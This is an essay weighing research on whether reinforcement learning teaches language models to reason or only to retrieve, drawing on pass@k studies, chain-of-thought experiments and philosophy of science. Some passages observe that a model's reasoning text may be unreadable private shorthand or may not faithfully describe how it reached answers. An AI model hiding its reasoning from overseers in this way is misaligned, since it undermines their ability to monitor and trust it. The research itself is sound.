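According to the retrieval-plus-verifier account, reasoning models still retrieve, but feedback from a verifier has improved their guesses. Its proponents have not listed results that would refute it, but three predictions seem to follow from it. Training should only raise the probability of outputs the model could already produce, gains should be limited to fields where a program can check the answers, and the meaning of the intermediate tokens should matter little.

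Most tests of these consequences used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot retrain commercial models or sample from them as they were before reinforcement learning. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Extending the results to larger models could cause errors in either direction, because a larger model probably has more correct solutions for training to bring out, but longer training might also add more that is new.

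### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to its *base model*, the version before that training. They measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, because average accuracy cannot show whether the base model could already solve a problem on rare occasions. If the base model catches up when both get many attempts, training has mostly made existing solutions more common.

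To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw n samples and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k samples contains a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups, 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, compared with 20% for a single attempt.

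At large k, pass@k is high even for problems a model rarely solves. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@256 of about 92% on that problem.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them at large k. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it was trained on competition mathematics.

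| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

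Some of the base model's successes could be guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found a correct argument for five of the six clear cases. But one of the two solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer partly by luck. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model uses a sound method, but it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 where it needs 905. The two errors cancel, which gives the right answer, 73.

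Later studies found similar patterns. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained one 61.4%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a smaller model had solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts.

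*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for factual questions, where the trained models' lead shrank as k approached 256. It concludes that training mainly makes facts the model already stores easier to recall, which is retrieval in almost the literal sense.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the trained model has to contribute. They ran the base and trained models side by side and used the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' preferences differed, at about 4% of positions. The base model wrote everything else, and the combination recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in pass@1. The base model could evidently write most of each solution but chose poorly at a few positions.

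### Problems that only the trained model solves

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it does make the model's attempts more alike, so rare solutions to other problems can disappear.

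Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Luck could explain some of the new successes, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail it 256 times in a row about 28% of the time.

The second experiment is more convincing. The model trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Training had no correct attempts to reinforce, so it could only make the wrong ones less likely.

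With the most common training method, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, because the method compares each attempt's score with the group average and every attempt scores zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding 20 worked examples from a teacher in each of three rounds. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A defender of the retrieval view can argue that the gain came from the teacher's text, which gave the models something new to retrieve.

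That reply does not work for the experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which had no teacher. The experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The researchers generated new puzzles in a programming language they invented for the game. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

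The model did not learn to solve the puzzles when Sun and colleagues rewarded only complete solutions. They then started with partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole test set. A proponent could reply that the model could already write useful fragments and that the verifier's partial credit selected them. That is probably true, but it would mean that training did more than make existing solutions more likely.

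Several other studies found that the trained model kept its lead:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on writing formal specifications for programs. At 256 attempts, it scored 96.3% after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before. Of roughly 300 problems, 33 were within reach only after training and one only before.
- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information. Two attempts by the trained model beat 16 by the original, although 16 is too few to show whether the original would eventually catch up.
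- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no new reach on mathematics, but some on tasks where one search depends on the result of another.
- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that at 128 attempts the trained model still led by 5 points on a programming test but by only 1.2 on the AIME, whose answers are easier to guess.

The evidence on longer training is mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 extra training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, but that does not show whether the base model could have reached the same answers with more attempts. Training Chen and colleagues' model for 20 passes through the problems instead of 5 hardly changed pass@1 on two harder tests but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

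The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it slightly lowered pass@32 in models that had already trained on worked solutions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a model that had only learned to predict text.

### Likelier steps and new solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains much of this disagreement by separating the ability to produce a complete solution from the ability to do each step. Reinforcement learning makes complete solutions more common in a model that already produces them occasionally. A model that can do every step but not put the steps together can learn the combination through reinforcement learning only if complete solutions turn up during training. In Qu's tests on three small models, some could do every step reliably but failed to improve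 until they had trained on a modest number of examples that combined the steps.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem on average once in 1,024 attempts, which gives a pass@256 of 22%. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 60% of its attempts. Before training, the model often got each step right but rarely completed the whole solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way.

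*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts, the claim that training only makes existing solutions likelier could therefore never fail, so testing it requires a limit on the number of attempts. With a limit of 128, the claim failed for Sun and colleagues' model.

A weaker version of the account has held up better in tests. It holds that training selects and combines methods a model already has but does not create new ones. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with renamed numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others asked for the unknown starting number. A version that had learned to work both forwards and backwards soon learned which method suited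 which problem, and got at least 95% right. Versions that had learned only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50%, and none developed the other method.

*OMEGA* (2025) similarly found large gains on the mathematical skills a model had practised, but scores near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues' models were also weakest on such problems. These results support the retrieval-plus-verifier account, but only for small models. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how many attempts the base version of its model would have needed to find the unit distance proof.

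### Tasks that no program can check

There is much less evidence on whether the gains stay within fields where answers can be checked. *SARL* (2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as largely tied to tasks with objective answers and automatic verifiers, as the account predicts. But developers have mostly trained models on such tasks, and models would improve first on the tasks they were trained on whether or not the account is right.

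A proper test would be to train a model only on problems with checkable answers, then have people compare its legal arguments or historical essays from before and after the training, without knowing which version wrote each one. If this writing improved as much as the model's mathematics, that would be strong evidence against the account. SARL proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of the correctness of its answers, which could extend training to fields without verifiers, but it does not report a comparison of this kind.

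*NeuReasoner* (2026) notes that the evidence for reasoning abilities hidden in base models comes mainly from mathematics and programming. It tried to bring out such abilities on other tasks, without tools, by having a single model approach each task in several ways. Risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty remained difficult. Base models may have less ability in those areas for training to bring out, but bringing out an ability this way differs from training on mathematics and measuring what transfers.

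Skills do not always transfer even within mathematics. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate a bouncing ball, where training on rotating containers and on rotating objects helped with problems that had both. Because transfer is so uneven in fields where answers can be checked, a failure to transfer to law or history would be only weak evidence of retrieval.

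Some of the measured gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that short training partly teaches a model to present its answer in the form the checker expects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a formatting effect, much larger than the gain in reasoning. Gains from formatting are unlikely to improve a model's essays.

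The gold-medal olympiad proofs of 2025 come closest to a counterexample, since no simple program can check a proof written in ordinary language. However, DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs, and other companies may have done something similar. The proofs count against the prediction only if "verifier" means a program that checks answers exactly. The prediction about transfer remains untested.

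### Wrong steps, dots and deleted text

More direct evidence supports the claim that the meaning of intermediate tokens matters little. Kambhampati and colleagues summarise a set of 2025 experiments with small models that learned to imitate A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps one list of positions to explore and another of positions it has finished exploring. Each training example recorded the changes to these lists, followed by the final plan. Because the format was exact, software could check the steps as well as the plan.

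The correctness of a model's steps was only loosely correlated with the correctness of its plan. Even a model trained only on correct records sometimes wrote invalid steps and then a valid plan. Some models trained on noisy or irrelevant records did as well as that model or better.

So a model can learn this task without meaningful steps in its training data, but models may still use such steps when they have them. A model trained on irrelevant text may learn to disregard it and find the plan another way, particularly if the problems are small enough to solve without writing out intermediate steps.

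A 2024 paper from New York University had already replaced the steps with strings of dots, which Quanta Magazine reports could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots can help because each extra token gives the network more computation before it has to answer. But since every dot is the same, the model cannot write an intermediate result into one and continue from it. Dots should therefore help most with parallel calculations and least with long chains in which each step depends on the one before. William Merrill, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta only that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

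In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley tested leading open reasoning models on mathematics questions. They found that 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that deleting half of the steps barely lowered the scores. Reasoning models often recheck their work, and a check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer. People could probably also remove much of their rough work after solving a problem.

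Zhang and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Their trained model began its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The word has no mathematical content, so the result fits Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling to jog one's memory.

The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking something, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Later in the answer, at the points where the two models disagreed, accuracy was 18.4% with the trained model's words and 14.7% with the base model's own first choices. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model were ordinary content words.

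### Do long problems need meaningful notes?

None of these experiments had a model solve a long, hard problem with meaningless intermediate tokens. The evidence that such problems need meaningful tokens is indirect. GPT-5 was far better at long multiplication when it wrote thousands of tokens first, but OpenAI hides that text, so the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from the intermediate results it wrote down.

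The ARC-AGI-3 games are more informative. GPT-6 Astra did much better when it kept its earlier private reasoning than when the harness discarded it after each move. If the reasoning only helped Astra retrieve what it already knew from training, it could have produced new reasoning on every turn. The earlier reasoning was probably useful because it recorded what Astra had learned about the game. But the harness that kept the reasoning also summarised long histories, so keeping the reasoning does not explain the whole difference.

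Text can be useful to a model without being readable to people. Kambhampati and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, and Astra wrote its notes in a private shorthand. The text also does not have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts reinforcement learning rewards such accuracy.

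One could test whether the content of a strong model's notes matters by stopping the model halfway through a long problem and either changing one intermediate result or replacing its notes with equally long notes from another problem. If the content matters, changing the result should lead to a predictable wrong answer, and replacing the notes should make the model start again or fail. So far, the prediction that content matters little has held for small models on short tasks, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that it fails on longer ones.

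## Whether the new explanations refine the view or only protect it

When a prediction fails, the people who made it can give up their theory or change an assumption they used to derive the prediction. Good scientists do both, so adding explanations after o1 and o3 does not count against Kambhampati and Chollet. The additions should be judged by whether they made their views easier or harder to test.

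### Why one result cannot refute a theory

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, this showed that at least one of Newton's assumptions was false, but not which one. Physicists committed to the projectiles could have kept them and changed another assumption. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer which organ is ill from symptoms that affect the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it.

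The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people make drastic enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. They could dismiss an observation as a hallucination, or even revise a law of logic.

The prediction that a language model would score near zero on renamed Blocksworld problems also rests on several assumptions:

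- language models retrieve;
- new names remove the cues that retrieval needs;
- the training data contain no close copies of the renamed problems;
- training for reasoning does not change the kind of system a model is;
- the grading is correct.

o1-preview solved 52.8% of the problems, so at least one of these assumptions had to be wrong. A critic would reject the first. Kambhampati's group initially rejected the fourth, by calling o1 a new kind of system, and checked the third by using random strings as names. Any of these choices is logically consistent with the result, so judging them requires a further standard.

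### Neptune and Vulcan

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper accepted an added hypothesis only if it made the whole theory more testable, so that the theory ruled out more possible observations than before. He also listed four ways to protect a theory without meeting this condition: inventing a hypothesis for the occasion, changing a definition, questioning the experimenter's reliability, or questioning the theorist's competence. He allowed useful changes of definition, but only if scientists then tested the revised theory as a new one.

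In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Worrall (2003) points out in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* that Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams introduced an eighth planet specifically to solve this problem. But their hypothesis also implied roughly where the planet was and how heavy it was. Le Verrier presented his predicted position on August 31, 1846. According to the American Physical Society, astronomers in Berlin looked there on September 23 and in less than an hour found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

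Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's laws either, because its closest point to the Sun moved slightly too far each century. In September 1859, Le Verrier suggested that the cause was an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, or a belt of asteroids too close to the Sun to be visible (MacTutor's *12th September*). Vulcan would sometimes cross the face of the Sun as a black spot, so he asked observers to watch for it. A man named Lescarbault wrote that he had already seen a small planet that March, according to an old magazine article reproduced by Electric Scotland. But later searches failed to confirm Vulcan's existence. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century without an extra planet (Lynge's *A Confirmation of the General Theory of Relativity*).

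Vulcan satisfied Popper's rule, as Neptune did, because astronomers could look for it and fail to find it. Satisfying the rule makes a hypothesis worth testing but does not show that it is true. The proposed asteroid belt was a weaker hypothesis because astronomers could not have seen it even if it existed.

In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1978) judged series of theories rather than single theories. He described a research programme as a *hard core* of claims that its supporters defend and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be right. It is degenerating if its changes only accommodate known results. Proposing Neptune to explain Uranus's orbit was progressive in this sense because astronomers then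 found the planet. Proposing Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit also predicted a new planet, but the prediction failed.

Lakatos counted a fact as new only if earlier knowledge had made it improbable, so predicting a second white swan after seeing one would not count. He also held that scientists should not treat a theory as refuted until they have a better one, and that a young programme may need decades to produce results. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory before Einstein provided a replacement.

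It is difficult to say exactly when one theory rules out more than another. Worrall explains that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed why Popper's definitions fail. A theory that there are seven planets and a theory that there are eight each rule out the other's number, so neither rules out everything the other does and more. In practice, one has to name the particular outcomes that each new explanation rules out.

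### Judging the five responses

The table compares five responses to the success of reasoning models.

| Response | Stated before the result? | New outcome that it rules out | What the original claim lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compiles the verifier's signal into the model | Partly, in February 2024 | Gains on problems that the base model never solves | The claim that language models cannot plan alone |
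| o3 searches for programs | No | The same score from GPT-4's architecture with more computing power | The claim that language models cannot build new programs |
| The test problems were in the training data | Yes, as a general warning | High scores on problems unlike any in the training data | Nothing |
| Reasoning models are costly and offer no guarantees | Guarantees yes, cost no | None that bears on retrieval | Its focus on what models can do |
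| Models still fail harder tests | Usually, for each new test | High scores on the new test | The old test as evidence of a limit |

In February 2024, Kambhampati's group recommended training models on plans that critics had approved, but it did not predict that this would let a model solve half of the renamed problems on its own. The full explanation, that training compiles the verifier's signals into the model, came only after o1 and R1.

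Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the account works only if the base model is sometimes right. This condition rules out some results, but it follows mainly from how reinforcement learning works. Someone who believes that models reason would expect it too, because a model learns little from reinforcement when all its answers are wrong. The condition therefore gives little support to the retrieval part of the account. Sun and colleagues' small model is also a counterexample to the strict version of the condition, since it learned to solve puzzles that it had always failed.

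The results of reasoning models weakened the original claim more than its proponents acknowledged. Its main evidence had been GPT-4's collapse on renamed problems, but by April 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues described the progress of o1 and R1 on these problems as impressive, though far from the robustness that practical applications need. They may well have been right about robustness, but whether a model plans reliably is a different question from whether it can plan at all.

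Chollet published his program-search explanation on the day of o3's result, so it was not a prediction. He used it to explain why his earlier claim no longer applied to o3, rather than to defend that claim. DeepSeek's R1 was later evidence against his view that the gains required a new architecture, but he correctly forecast that o3 would score low on ARC-AGI-2.

Contamination is a good explanation when it is specific. Valmeekam and colleagues could test whether o1-preview had just remembered the published names, and the model's partial success with random strings showed that memory of those names was not the whole explanation. The vaguer claim that a company may have trained its model on enough similar problems is more like Le Verrier's invisible asteroids, because nobody has said how similar the problems must be and outsiders cannot search the data. Chollet deserves credit for stating his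 exception in advance, but that did not make it testable. The companies share the blame, since they could let independent auditors search their training data.

The objections about cost and guarantees are useful to anyone choosing a planner, but a system can be expensive or fallible and still plan. The cost objection even fits poorly with retrieval. Kambhampati and colleagues note that the cost of systems that do extra work on each question grows, at best, in proportion to the computational complexity of the problem. We would expect this if the system works the problem out. A system that looks up an answer should need more time for a longer answer, but not for a harder problem with an equally short answer.

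Proposing a harder test is a way to make the kind of risky prediction Popper wanted. The criteria for beating ARC-AGI-3 were announced in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra met them in September. A new test protects the retrieval view only if someone argues that a system that fails it must have passed the old one by retrieval. That does not follow, just as being unable to solve a cubic equation does not mean that a person failed to solve a quadratic one.

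### The case for refinement

The strongest point in the account's favour is that Kambhampati had described both of its parts before the models succeeded. LLM-Modulo came seven months before o1 and already separated a model that guesses from a verifier that selects. Moving the verifier into training was a natural extension of that design, and it explains why the largest gains came in mathematics and programming.

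The account also led to at least one surprising finding. If intermediate tokens are a model's reasoning, training it on nonsensical ones should ruin its performance. In April 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues questioned whether the tokens used in training need to be correct. Quanta Magazine reports that his lab found that year that their correctness did not matter on one formal task. Lakatos would count this as a new fact, because it was unlikely on the view that the tokens are reasoning.

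However, the finding concerns the text a model writes, and a model could do a calculation inside its network while writing irrelevant words. The experiment that replaced the intermediate tokens with strings of dots fits this possibility better than it fits Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling to jog one's memory. Mumbling may help someone remember an answer by producing a related word, which a row of identical dots cannot do.

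### The case for rescue

Kambhampati wrote in the 2024 paper that further training on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval. This statement first raised the suspicion that the account protects the view from refutation, because a model's failure after such training would support his view and its success would count as retrieval.

The same paper proposed renaming as a separate test. A trained model that did equally well with new names would have been a serious problem for the view, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since come close to equal performance on the competition tasks. A proponent can respond that the model has become better at retrieving when the names are unfamiliar, but then renaming no longer distinguishes retrieval from planning. Kambhampati's group has not said which test should replace it.

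The definition causes a deeper problem because "probabilistic reconstruction", read literally, covers everything a language model writes, whatever happens inside it. Similarly, if a chemist made a melting point of about 327 °C part of the definition of lead, no sample could refute the statement that lead melts at that temperature, because a metal that melted at any other temperature would not count as lead.

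Proponents could define retrieval as using skills stored in the model's parameters. This definition would exclude very little, because almost everything a trained model can do depends on its parameters.

The comparison with a compiler has the same difficulty, because a compiled multiplication program still multiplies. There are 900 million nine-digit numbers, so a table with the product of every pair would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries, whereas a program that calculates the products takes a few lines. If training compiles reasoning, the model contains a procedure and runs it on new inputs, which is different from looking up a stored answer.

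Proponents can keep the word "retrieval" meaningful only by saying that models store answers and fragments but not general procedures. Kambhampati's July 2026 remark that models probably do not learn the algorithm most of the time comes close to this claim. It is the best version of his view because evidence could show it to be false.

His account of how training improves a model's guesses therefore refines the view. It rules out particular results, and experiments have supported parts of it in small models. The claim that the improved model is still only retrieving seems mainly to protect the view, because the account would make almost the same predictions about training without that claim.

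### The same standard for "models reason"

People who believe that models reason also have to explain failures. Sébastien Bubeck blamed Apple's puzzle results on a training quirk that newer models lack, but he did so after the results, and Quanta's article does not describe the quirk. His explanation can still be tested, because it implies that GPT-5.5 should not collapse on small River Crossing puzzles when it has plenty of tokens to work with. Until someone publishes that test, the explanation remains an unconfirmed hypothesis, as the planet Vulcan was when it was proposed in 1859 to explain Mercury's orbit.

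OpenAI's explanation of its low ARC-AGI-3 score, which blamed the harness, has held up better. It implied that scores would rise if the harness kept the model's reasoning, so it could be tested even though it sounded like a convenient excuse. Scores did rise in OpenAI's own rerun, and later in ARC Prize's test of another model, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games. This is much closer to the successful prediction of Neptune, although other changes to the harness may have caused part of the gain.

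Other defences are compatible with any result. One example is "jagged intelligence", a phrase mentioned in Quanta that people use for models that succeed at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Any mixture of successes and failures fits this description unless someone says in advance where the failures will occur.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about names of this kind in a 1976 paper that Quanta discusses. He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The same exercise works for "reasoning" and "retrieval". If Kambhampati and Bubeck both had to call the process G0034, they could disagree only about what it will do in an experiment. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably,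 whether or not they call it reasoning.

### Results that would refute the retrieval-plus-verifier account

Popper held that refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. For reasoning models, this means results from several models, preferably with public training data so that researchers can check for contamination. Proponents of the retrieval view should also agree in advance that a result would count against it. Otherwise they could always reply that the model had retrieved a general procedure, which would change what "retrieval" means.

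As Kambhampati and his group now state the account, any of these results would refute an important part of it:

- **Much longer problems.** Researchers train a model only on problems of up to 10 steps, and it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If it has learned the general procedure, it should solve about 90% of 100-step problems (0.999¹⁰⁰). The account predicts a much earlier collapse, so a score near 90% would refute the claim that models do not learn the algorithm.
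- **A new method.** After reinforcement learning, a model reliably uses a method that appears neither in its public training data nor in 10,000 attempts by its base version. If none of those attempts used the method, the base version's rate of using it was probably below 0.03%, so training did more than make an existing habit common.
- **Equal success in invented domains.** A model plans as well under newly generated rules as in famous domains like Blocksworld, on problems that take a conventional planner the same amount of search. A system that depends on remembered examples should do worse under the new rules.
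- **Transfer to fields without verifiers.** In a blind comparison, training only on mathematics and programming improves a model's legal or historical writing about as much as its mathematics.
- **Notes that control the answer.** On a long problem, a strong model gives the predicted wrong answer when researchers change one result in its notes, and fails when they replace the notes with irrelevant text.
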